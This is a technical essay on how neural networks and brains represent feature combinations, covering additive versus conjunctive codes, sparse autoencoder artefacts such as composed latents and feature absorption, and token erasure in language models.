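Bernardi and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys that had learned two sets of rules for the same four images. For each image, the rules determined whether the monkey should release a button or keep holding it, and whether a correct response earned a reward. All the rules changed together every 50 to 70 trials, without any signal. After seeing one or more images under the new rules, the monkeys did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under those rules, so they seemed to infer the change.

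Four images and two sets of rules make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. In the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, probes for several variables generalised to new conditions, and linear probes could also decode many of the other splits. An additive code with some interaction would produce both results, which also appeared in simulated multi-layer networks.

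An earlier study of monkeys' prefrontal cortex found even richer combinations. The monkeys had to remember two objects in order, for one of two kinds of test, which made 24 conditions. The activity reached the maximum of 24 dimensions, compared with fewer than eight for simulated neurons that each represented only one aspect of the task. The researchers had recorded only 237 neurons, so for larger populations they created extra ones by relabelling the objects in the recordings. The number of dimensions fell when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the combinations mattered for behaviour. Few neurons responded to just one condition, so the code did not use a separate neuron for each combination.

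Practice can also make a representation more general. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026), monkeys learned a task in which colours indicated the context. Early in training, a neuron's context preference with one pair of colours did not predict its preference with another pair (a correlation of −0.15, not significant). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a probe for context trained on one pair also worked on the other. We therefore can't assume that practice always moves a code towards separate units for combinations.

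### When generalisation requires an additive code

If a network has to recognise familiar properties in new combinations, an additive code has an obvious advantage. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that under certain conditions it is the only option. They consider a fixed network that turns images into vectors, with linear readouts for properties such as shape and colour. They make three demands:

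- **Divisibility:** the readouts can express every combination of properties.
- **Transferability:** readouts trained on any permitted subset of combinations correctly identify each property in all the others.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted subsets assign the same probabilities to every image.

For k properties with two values each, the proof covers two kinds of training subset. The first is any subset with just over half of the combinations (2^(k−1) + 1). The second contains k + 1 combinations, made up of a starting combination and k variants that each change one property. The proof assumes that training uses gradient descent (adjusting weights in small steps to reduce the error) on a standard classification loss.

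Such training ends up with the boundary that has the widest margin between the two classes. Stability then requires every training example to lie on the edge of that margin, so the score for one property can't depend on the others. Changing a property must therefore shift the vector by the same amount in every combination, and the shifts for different properties must be perpendicular. Conversely, a code with this structure meets all three requirements.

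The word "requires" in the title depends heavily on the stability condition. The mixture from the table, whose conjunctive unit has strength 0.5, satisfies transferability because readouts trained on any three of its four conditions correctly classify the fourth. It fails stability because readouts trained on different sets of conditions give the conjunctive unit different weights, and so assign different probabilities. Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice. Their theorem therefore rules out a conjunctive unit in an ideal code, but a network that has one can still generalise well.

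Their lower bound on dimensions rests on weaker assumptions. The vectors need at least k dimensions for linear readouts to identify k properties in all combinations, however many values each property has. Six properties with ten values each make a million combinations, but six dimensions can be enough. An additive code builds all of these combinations from 60 vectors, one for each value of each property. In synthetic experiments, models trained with one common loss used close to the minimum number of dimensions, while those trained with another needed about twice as many.

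Real vision models fit the theory only partly. Uselis and colleagues tested several models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, and DINO learns from images alone. An additive code explained 40% to 60% of the variance in the part of the activation that the probes used, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The directions for different properties were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.09 to 0.12, against 0.32 in an untrained network.

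An additive code leaves a substantial part unexplained. In one of the datasets, dSprites, each image shows a simple shape and is fully determined by six properties, so whatever an additive code misses there must be some kind of interaction between these properties. The interaction need not be a unit for a particular combination, since rotation, for example, changes the image of a square differently from that of a heart.

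Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on a different 10%. In all three datasets, models with more additive codes did better on the new combinations. But they compared whole models, so better training could have both made the codes more additive and raised the accuracy.

The theory also assigns one list of properties to each image, so it does not address the binding problem. A network that has to recognise new combinations and also keep objects apart would need more than a sum of colours and shapes. It could, for example, use a mostly additive code with some units for combinations.

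### Matching colours with shapes in CLIP

CLIP, a vision-language model (VLM) that processes both images and text, often gets wrong which attribute belongs to which object. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) looked for the cause in CLIP's image network. They made 500 images with one to five simple objects, drawn from five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each of 24,576 neurons, they took the 30 images that activated it most and counted how often each of the 16 shapes, colours and positions appeared. They then studied the neurons that were most selective for particular features.

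Many of these neurons responded to more than one feature. One in layer 16 responded to circles, squares, pink and red. Any one of these was enough to activate it, so it is polysemantic rather than conjunctive.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues suspected that this sharing of neurons causes the mistakes about attributes. They scored each pair of features by how much their neurons overlapped, then checked how well the network's final vectors kept the two features apart. Pairs with more overlap were closer together and easier to confuse, but the researchers call the correlation weak.

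Their evidence doesn't establish the cause. Confusing one feature with another is a different error from attaching the right colour to the wrong shape, and they did not alter any neurons to see whether the mistakes changed. The neurons they examined are also the outputs of a purely linear step, so there is little reason to expect each to represent a single feature. An additive code would lose the information about which colour belongs to which shape even if every feature had a direction perpendicular to the others and no neurons were shared.

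One of their examples fits an additive code well. They showed CLIP an image containing a red square and a green circle and highlighted the regions that contributed to its match with "a green square". These regions covered both objects, as we would expect if CLIP scored "green" and "square" separately. For "a green circle", they covered the circle. But this is a single image, and highlighted regions are only indirect evidence of how CLIP represents colour and shape together.

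### Readable does not mean used

All these tests show only that a linear readout can recover information from an activation, not that later layers do so. In the months task, a probe could have read the language model's well-organised interactions between the second and third months, yet removing those interactions made almost no difference to the model's answers.

Marks counts a cue as linearly represented if a probe can read it, but notes that he would normally also require the model to use the direction the probe finds. To test whether Llama-2-13B uses the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not", an experimenter would have to remove the exclusive-or direction, keep the directions for the two individual cues, and see whether the model's predictions change.

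## Whether sparse autoencoders find combinations or create them

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) doesn't require experimenters to choose which combinations to look for in advance, as a probe does. It is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them for each input. Researchers call each dictionary entry a *latent*, and usually work out what it represents from the inputs that activate it. Some latents respond to combinations, such as one particular person or a two-word phrase. But SAE training favors such latents even when the first network has an additive code, so a latent for a combination may exist only in the dictionary and not in the network.

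### Why the training objective favours combinations

For an activation x, an SAE computes the strengths of its latents, f, and then a reconstruction, x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder (W_enc and b_enc) determines which latents are active, and each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction of one latent. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

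where m is the number of latents. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the *L1 penalty*, which adds up the strengths, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. All the directions have length 1. Without this rule, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, point out, training could shrink the penalty for free by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

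*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) illustrates the bias towards combinations with a red triangle. Suppose there are two colours and two shapes, each with its own direction of length 1, and all four directions are perpendicular. The network represents a red triangle as the sum of the red and triangle directions, with no extra direction for the combination. An SAE with separate latents for colours and shapes reconstructs this sum with two latents, each at strength 1. An SAE with a "red triangle" latent needs only that latent, at strength 1.41, because the sum has length √2.

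| | Separate latents | Combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents for a red triangle | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Entries for two colours and two shapes | 4 | 4 |
| Entries for ten colours and ten shapes | 20 | 100 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the combined one whenever there is room for it. The combined dictionary needs no extra entries for two colours and two shapes, but for ten of each it needs 100 entries instead of 20, and a small dictionary may need the extra 80 for other things. This suggests that combined latents should become more common as dictionaries grow. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, made this argument with three colours and three shapes, where a large SAE could learn nine combinations instead of the six features that the network uses.

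A combined latent has to be active for a red triangle and inactive for a red square, and the SAE can compute this even if the network does not. Its encoder can add the readouts for "red" and "triangle", subtract 1 and multiply the result by 1.41. This gives 1.41 for a red triangle, 0 for a red square or a blue triangle, and a negative number, which the ReLU turns into 0, for a blue square. The latent therefore meets the second criterion for a chunk, because it is inactive whenever either part is missing, but the threshold that makes it inactive is in the SAE, not the network.

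A *TopK* SAE has no L1 penalty. It keeps the k strongest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. Training similarly favors combined latents, because a combined latent takes up one of the k places instead of two, and another latent can use the free place to reduce the error elsewhere.

The example favours combinations because every coloured thing in it has a shape, so the dictionary doesn't need a latent for "red" alone, and because both features always have strength 1. If their strengths vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a single latent for "red triangle" can match their sum but not their ratio, and on average it misses an eighth of the squared length of the activation. Whether the combined latent is still worth having then depends on λ.

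### Toy models and absorption

We can't tell whether an SAE has invented a combination unless we know the true features, and for a real network we don't. In 2024, Anders, Neo and colleagues therefore used toy models, where the experimenter chooses the features. Their finding is the title of their report, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Leask and colleagues cite it as support for the prediction that a sparsity penalty produces composed latents even when the underlying features are independent.

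SAEs don't always create combinations, though. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) trained SAEs of different widths on artificial activations they built from 70 known features. They compared the latents active when two features appeared together to those active when either appeared alone. In wide enough SAEs the two sets matched closely, as they should if each feature has its own latents. A dictionary would need 2,415 entries to cover every pair of 70 features, far more than it would need to cover every pairing of two colours and two shapes.

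*Feature absorption*, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is a related effect that requires no extra entries. It involves a general feature and a more specific one that implies it. Martin-Linares and Ling give the example of a latent for numerical quantities that stops responding to dates and percentages once those have their own latents. The general latent still looks as if it represents all numbers, but it misses these cases.

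The same arithmetic explains why an L1 penalty favors absorption. Let a be the direction for "number" and b the direction for "date", and suppose the network represents a date as a + b. With separate latents for a and b, a date has an L1 penalty of 2. If the date latent has the direction (a + b)/√2 instead, the penalty falls to 1.41, and the number latent can stay inactive on dates. The number latent's encoder only has to project onto a − b, which gives 1 for an ordinary number and 0 for a date. Both dictionaries have two entries and reconstruct everything perfectly, so the one with absorption always has the lower loss.

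Absorption is easy to mistake for replacement, in which a combination's own direction takes the place of its parts, because the SAE's latent for "number" doesn't fire when the number is a date. But the network's activation still contains the direction for "number" at full strength, and a probe for "number" would find it. To test whether the parts of a combination have become less accessible, we therefore have to examine the network's activations rather than the SAE's latents.

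### Taking latents apart

To test trained dictionaries for composition, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They compared the SAEs by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call *stitching*. If adding a latent reduces the error, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If adding it increases the error, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which is now represented twice.

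Both kinds were common. As a rule of thumb, a latent was new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary. Some of the other latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

Stitching gives us a rough way to separate combinations that an SAE found from those it created. A dictionary that already has the parts gains no information from a created combination, which is only their sum, but it does gain information from a latent for a real conjunctive unit. One candidate is a latent for the phrase "make sure", which appeared in the 1,536-entry dictionary. The nearest latents in the 768-entry dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose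 only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary clearly lacked something there, but with only 768 entries, it may have lacked a simple cue rather than a unit for the phrase.

To break down latents that seemed to be combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose inputs are the directions of another SAE's latents. It reconstructed the 49,152 directions from one of their larger dictionaries using 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

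The researchers tested whether such decompositions make sense by giving a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asking it to choose the right latent out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so the larger dictionary seems to consist partly of combinations of the smaller one's latents.

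This is good evidence that many latents have meaningful parts, but not that they consist only of those parts. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. If a latent has the direction a + b + c, where c is a real conjunctive unit and all three are perpendicular and equally strong, a and b account for two thirds of its squared length. The unexplained 45% could therefore easily include conjunctive units, though it may also come from compressing 49,152 directions into so few meta-latents.

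We should expect a remainder for Einstein. The sum of "German", "scientist" and "famous" also fits Max Planck, so a network that distinguishes the two must represent something more, even if that is only a feature for the name.

Grids of combinations, such as colours and shapes, allow a more direct check. If the network's code is additive, the directions for "red triangle" and "blue square" must have the same sum as those for "red square" and "blue triangle", because both pairs contain the same four parts. Any difference between the sums is the interaction term from the earlier decomposition, computed on the dictionary's directions instead of on activations.

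### Training against composed latents

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to prevent composition during training. He trained a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalised every latent that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. The penalty for latent i is

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

where dᵢ is the latent's direction, d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and close to 0 for a direction that the meta-SAE can't build from its parts. The two networks train in turns, so the meta-SAE keeps looking for new shared parts while the main SAE moves away from the old ones.

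The main test used layer 20 of GPT-2 Large and a dictionary of 20,480 latents.

| Measure | Change with the penalty |
|---|---|
| Average correlation between pairs of latents | −7.5% |
| Score for how well a description predicts a latent's activity | +7.6% (0.230 to 0.248) |
| Reconstruction error | +9.3% |
| Increase in the language model's loss when it runs on the reconstruction | 3.1% instead of 2.5% |

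The gains are modest and may be smaller than they look. The baseline, an ordinary SAE, had an average correlation of 0.00227, but four other ordinary SAEs averaged 0.00215. Measured against those four, the reduction is only about 2%. The score for descriptions improved in only 51.6% of matched pairs of latents. A stronger penalty made the correlations worse. In Gemma 2 9B, a larger model, the same settings improved the score for descriptions by 8.6%, but Levinson regards that result as provisional because the co-occurrence test there used too little data to be conclusive.

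His examples also differ from the red triangle. An ordinary SAE had one latent for "too" that covered both "too hot" and "me too", and the penalised SAE had a latent for each. A latent for "cookies" split into one for biscuits and one for web tracking. Each original latent was polysemantic, responding to either of two meanings, so the penalty separated alternatives rather than parts that occur together. The examples therefore don't show whether the method breaks up conjunctions that an SAE has created. The penalty could also do harm where a conjunction is real, because it penalises a latent with the direction a + b + c to the extent that a and b account for that direction.

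### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs of increasing size should converge on a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms. They start from one postulate. Every activation is a sum

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where the a's are fixed directions, the z's are zero or positive, and at most K of them are above zero for any input. M can be much larger than the number of dimensions. The directions also have to be well-behaved, which means that no small group of them comes close to cancelling out. Formally, if A is the matrix of directions, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every vector v with at most 2K non-zero entries, with some fixed γ above zero. This guarantees that the activation determines which atoms are present and how strongly.

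Their uniqueness theorem covers any well-behaved dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly. It assumes that every set of K atoms occurs together in some inputs, with enough variety in their strengths. Under that assumption, any such dictionary must use at least K latents for some input, and one with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K for some input. A dictionary with M entries that never uses more than K latents per input must consist of the atoms themselves, in some order.

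As an analogy, suppose you are inventing a vocabulary with very few words, and every day you see a tree beside a sidewalk from your window. You might invent "sidewalktree", which saves a word in the dictionary and a word in most descriptions. But that word alone can't describe a tree in a field. You would need a second word, and would have to say something like "sidewalktree, nosidewalk". Your dictionary would then have as many entries as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and you would use more words to describe the lone tree.

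The game and the red triangle lead to different conclusions because they involve different kinds of data. Trees often occur without pavements, whereas in the coloured shapes a colour never occurs without a shape. The coloured shapes fail the theorem's richness condition, since red and blue never occur together and the strengths never vary, so a dictionary of combinations can describe each input with one latent instead of two. Natural text probably contains both situations.

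The theorem also excludes by definition the kind of dictionary that worries Smith and Leask and colleagues. A dictionary with entries for "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree" can describe the lone tree and still use one fewer latent for the daily view. It isn't well-behaved, because the third direction is a combination of the first two, so the three can cancel. Ordinary SAE training still allows such a dictionary, and the L1 penalty favors it.

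### Testing the theory

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom, so Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem, the *recovery principle*. Under this theorem, a small dictionary with close to the lowest possible error recovers the most common atoms. Recovery is guaranteed for an atom that occurs more often, by some constant factor, than all the atoms that don't fit into the dictionary combined. Any two atoms must also sometimes occur apart, since no method can separate features that always coincide. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the atoms falls with the square of their rank, a dictionary of m entries is guaranteed to recover only a number of atoms proportional to √m. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more.

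The theory makes three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents:

- **Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.** Of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096, 72.6% had a match in all five larger dictionaries for one model and 69.4% for the other. A match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
- **Dictionaries from different data should share latents.** Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of training sets. For principal components, which are the directions of largest variation in the data, the figure was at most 15% and typically 1%.
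- **Large enough dictionaries should have both general and specific latents.** On three hierarchies (first letters of words, places and species), latents at every level matched the true categories best, on average, in the two largest dictionaries.

The first result's threshold of 0.7 is too low to exclude mixtures. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, so "red triangle" would count as a match for "red". Peng and colleagues also compared when latents were active, a test that is harder for a mixture to pass. If half of all shapes are red and half of those are triangles, the activities of "red" and "red triangle" have a correlation of only 0.58. By this measure, with the same threshold, 59.7% and 66.4% of latents reappeared in every larger dictionary. This is much better evidence that larger dictionaries don't simply break everything into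 narrower combinations.

The third prediction implies that a general latent that fails to activate on some inputs because of absorption should eventually recover. Peng and colleagues found cases of this. The table shows how often the latent for words beginning with "a" was active on words with four longer beginnings.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
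| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words in place of the general one. The largest dictionary still had the specific latents, but the general one was active again.

Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with *molecules*, which are latents whose direction is a mixture of several atoms. Suppose there are atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with only one latent available for them learns a blend that responds to any pet. With two latents, it learns "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", so no latent responds to pets in general. With three, it can learn each atom separately. In the middle dictionary above, the latent for "ab" was such a mixture, with roughly 0.85 of the direction for "ab" in the largest dictionary and 0.36 of the direction for "a".

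Some molecules are not combinations in the sense of a chunk. In the dictionary of 4,096, the word "transform", the Transformers films, electrical transformers and geometric transformations could each activate the same polysemantic latent. They had separate latents in the largest dictionary. "Pet + dog", by contrast, is active only when both atoms are present. We can't distinguish these cases from a latent's direction alone, so we also need to know when it is active.

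### Which dictionary holds the parts?

Leask and colleagues describe the latents of a large dictionary as combinations of latents from a small one, while Peng and colleagues describe the latents of a small dictionary as combinations of latents from a large one. Each group treats the other's compounds as its basic parts. We can't tell from a decomposition alone which latents are basic, because we can often write either set of directions as linear combinations of the other.

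Part of the disagreement may come from how many latents each group allowed to be active. In Leask and colleagues' SAEs, the average number of active latents rose only from 39.5 with 1,536 latents to 42.4 with 49,152. Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 in their small dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller ones too, the latent for "a" was no longer temporarily lost. They conclude that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. This agrees with the red-triangle calculation, where combining is favored only because it avoids the penalty for a second active latent.

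If this is right, Leask and colleagues' large dictionaries contain compounds because their training allowed too few active latents, and allowing more should split "Einstein" into parts or reduce it to whatever is unique to him. Existing methods could test this prediction on GPT-2. The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, because each of Leask and colleagues' activations belongs to one token, while each of Peng and colleagues' describes a whole text and probably needs more features.

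That difference also limits how far the results apply to language models in general. Peng and colleagues tested two *embedding models*, which turn a text into a single vector for purposes such as search. They did not test the layers in which a text-generating model computes its next token, and they call doing so the natural next step.

We can't use the postulate to determine whether networks have conjunctive units, because it assumes that every activation is a sum of atoms. A unit for "A and B" could enter only as a separate atom, active only when the atoms for A and B are. Such an atom breaks the condition that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other. The theorem for hierarchies doesn't cover it either, because that theorem deals with specific features that have one general feature above them, and "A and B" has two. So the theory predicts that compounds created by the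 autoencoder will split into their atoms in a large enough dictionary, but it doesn't yet predict what happens to compounds that the network itself represents as single units.

### Adding an adjective to a noun

If latents corresponded to separate properties, adding an adjective to a noun would add latents and remove none, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik and colleagues tested this on language models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They made 200 sequences that began with a sentence such as "This is a shovel" and added up to five adjectives, one at a time. At each step, they recorded which latents were active on the noun.

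Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents switched off. Even one adjective switched off a substantial share, and the share grew with the number of adjectives and often with depth. In the artificial activations with 70 known features, wide SAEs had kept the latents of both parts, so SAEs can behave additively when the data are simple enough.

Composed latents would produce this result, because a latent for "yellow shovel" would replace the one for "shovel". But dictionaries are unlikely to have latents for many of these phrases. Absorption by broader latents, such as one for yellow objects, is a more plausible explanation. Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause, because *Matryoshka* SAEs lost latents in much the same way even though their training protects general latents from absorption.

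In the middle layers, about 60% of the latents that one adjective switched off had been active at an earlier layer of the same sentence. Most of these were close to zero on the noun, not strongly negative, so the network had apparently stopped representing the property there rather than actively suppressing it. Other latents may have switched off because the adjective changed the noun's position. In "This is a shovel", the noun comes directly after "a", so any latent for that position should switch off once "yellow" comes between them. Inserting a word that doesn't describe the object would show how much of the loss depends on meaning.

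We can't identify the parts of a combination from the list of active latents. If "shovel" is missing from that list, that is weak evidence that the network has replaced the parts with a chunk.

### Interactions between latents

Even if every latent represented a separate property, the network might combine these properties later. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measure how much of a model's behaviour depends on such combinations. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active latents at one layer, remove some of them from the activation and record the change in an output score, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. Let g(S) be the score when, of these 16 latents, only those in the set S remain. The rest of the activation stays fixed, including the part that the SAE fails to rebuild.

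They then fit g with a sum of separate effects, one for each latent. The *SAE additivity residual* is the share of the variation that this fit misses:

SAR₁ = variance of (g − best additive fit) / variance of g

SAR₂ is the same quantity with a term added for every pair of latents. When each latent is kept or removed with equal probability, SAR₁ is the interaction's share of the variance in the earlier decomposition, with latents in place of cues.

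Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets, so Ma and colleagues measured only 384 of them for each prompt. They fitted the sums to 256 of these and tested them on the other 128. They did this for six behaviours in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, at one fairly late layer in each model. The median SAR₁ was between 0.015 and 0.082 in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, so separate effects explained more than 91% of the variation for the median prompt in each.

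Adding pairs helped in every case. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from 0.978 to 0.996. A model with the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms did worse, so the improvement did not come merely from having more terms.

Ma and colleagues also tested rotated directions, replacing the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that had the same total and covered the same space. The mixtures did worse than the latents, with a larger SAR₁ in all 18 cases. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it was 0.120 against 0.022, though in one case the difference was tiny (0.0656 against 0.0646). If the later computation were just close to linear, the mixtures would have done as well as the latents. The SAE's directions are therefore closer than the random mixtures to the ones whose effects the network adds up.

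Interactions were usually larger in earlier layers. For copying a name in Mistral-7B, SAR₁ was 0.177 at layer 8 and 0.020 at layer 24. Less computation remains after a late layer, and the random mixtures showed a similar decline, so this doesn't mean later latents are better units. Interactions were also much larger when the researchers added 16 steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B at different layers and measured its accuracy on exam questions. The directions' separate effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained on new combinations, and including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%.

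A low SAR₁ may even be a sign of composed latents, and it isn't evidence against them. Suppose a behaviour depends on whether A and B are both present. If the SAE has a latent for each, the score is 1 only when both remain, and SAR₁ is 1/3. If the SAE has a single latent for "A and B", removing it removes the whole effect, and SAR₁ is 0. The interaction still exists in the second case, but the encoder computed it before the measurement began. SAR₁ shows whether we can add up the effects of a given set of latents, which matters for steering, but not whether any latent corresponds to a unit in the network.

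### A combination that the task requires

The addition features in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) are better candidates for combinations that the network itself computes. When the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. This feature promotes answers ending in 5, while a separate path estimates the size of the sum.

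The network has to form some conjunction of the two numbers' last digits somewhere between the input and the answer. If one number ends in 6 and we know nothing about the other, the sum is equally likely to end in any digit. The same is true for every other ending, so neither number has a separate effect on the sum's last digit, and all the variation comes from their interaction. A weighted sum of features for the two endings therefore can't pick out the sums that end in 5, just as it can't compute exclusive-or.

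A sparse dictionary entry for "6 plus 9" doesn't show that the network has a unit for that combination. Every addition pairs one of ten possible final digits with another, just as a coloured shape pairs one of ten colours with one of ten shapes, and in both cases a sparse dictionary gains from learning all 100 combinations. The network could instead represent the final digits as positions on a circle and add the angles, as the language model seemed to do in the months task. A sparse dictionary might then split one smooth computation into many separate entries.

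The features are less likely to be a pure artefact because they come from a kind of transcoder, as the chess features from Leela do. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of layers that combine the two endings, so it has to combine them too in order to output "ends in 5". An SAE that only reconstructs an activation could represent the endings separately without any loss.

Anthropic's researchers also suppressed the feature for one pair of endings and activated the feature for another, and the last digit of the answer changed accordingly. The later layers therefore use what the feature represents, so it comes closer to meeting the third criterion for a chunk than any latent known only from the inputs that activate it.

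But the change in the answer could come entirely from the new last digit, which many pairs of digits produce. Replacing "6 plus 9" with "7 plus 8" would be more informative, because both sums end in 5. If this replacement didn't change the model's behaviour, the later layers would be using only the sum's last digit and not treating the pair as a unit.

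## Words and names spread over several tokens

Language models often have to treat several inputs as one unit, because they receive tokens rather than words. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed list. Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023, receives "northeastern" as _n, ort, he and astern (the underscore marks a space). None of these pieces means "north" or "east". Capitalization also affects the split, so "Hawaii" becomes two tokens and "hawaii" four. The model has to assemble such words from their tokens, which researchers call *detokenization*.

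Words are a natural test case for chunks because we know exactly what the cues are and that the combination occurred many times in training. We also know where to look for the chunk. A transformer computes a separate activation for each token at every layer, and in these models information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token of a word is the first place where the model can represent the whole word.

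If a network represented the name "Star Wars" with an additive code, the activation at "Wars" would contain a vector for "Wars" and another for "the previous token was Star". Under replacement, it would contain a direction for the films instead of those two vectors.

### Neurons for compound words

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched the Pythia models for neurons that detect compound words. They chose 21 pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something different together than apart. A neuron qualified only if it was active on the pair but inactive when either word appeared with a different word, which is the control that the second criterion for a chunk requires.

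Many single neurons passed the test almost perfectly, but on a wider sample of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and also to "Coven" after "International". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those examples would not have guessed that the neuron responded to "prime factors".

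The network can still identify a phrase by combining several such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that were all active on "social security" and mostly inactive when only one of the words was present. Each had other triggers, some stronger, but the three rarely shared them. Suppose "social security" sets all three neurons to 1, and each neuron has a different second phrase that sets it to 2 and the other two to 0. No single neuron can then pick out "social security" with a threshold, because its second phrase activates it more. But the three values add up to 3 for "social security" and 2 for each of the other phrases, so a threshold of 2.5 on the sum separates them. The sum is a direction across shared neurons, which is the kind of conjunctive unit that Hänni and colleagues' construction predicts.

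This scheme suits text unusually well because only one two-token phrase can end at a given token, so the neurons never have to represent two such phrases at once. Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons in early layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as their model of phrase detection predicts.

The evidence shows what activates these neurons, but not whether later layers use the sum. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that needing several neurons to detect something doesn't establish superposition. A network could represent a living female soccer player with three ordinary neurons, one for each property. That explanation fits "social security" poorly, because each of the three neurons was mostly inactive for either word alone.

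### Token erasure

If a word's own direction replaces the vectors for its tokens, those tokens should become harder to read from the activation. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024). At each layer, they trained separate linear probes to identify the current token, the next token and each of the three previous tokens from a single activation. The training data were 428,000 tokens of general text.

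They then applied the probes to the last tokens of names, in factual prompts that the model completed correctly, and to the last tokens of words in 500 Wikipedia articles. In both cases, accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, for the last token itself as well as the tokens before it. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the probes became much less accurate at identifying both "Star" and "Wars".

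The drop was much smaller for the first and middle tokens of names, and single-token names still revealed the token before them at rates near 100%. The drop therefore depends on completing a combination and has little to do with names as such.

This is the most direct test of replacement so far, and it nearly meets the fourth criterion, which requires a readout that has not learned what the new unit stands for. Feucht and colleagues counted how often the tested sequences occurred in the probes' training text, and the median was zero. A typical probe therefore could not have learned a direction for "Star Wars" and inferred "Star" from it.

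Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into an *erasure score* for any sequence of n tokens:

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (2n + 1)

Here δ(t, i) is the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at token t gives to the correct token i places away. The sum covers every token t in the sequence and, for each one, the two tokens before it (i = −1 and −2). Each term is added if the earlier token is in the sequence and subtracted otherwise. The separate term δ(q, 0) is the drop in the probability that a probe at the last token, q, gives to that token itself.

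For example, suppose the probes at "Wars" in "I saw Star Wars" lose 0.8 for "Star" and 0.8 for "Wars", and the three comparisons with tokens outside the name lose 0.1 each. The score for "Star Wars" is (0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3)/5, or 0.26. Without the negative terms, a fragment such as "gary" from "Calgary" could score well even when its last token had also lost "Cal".

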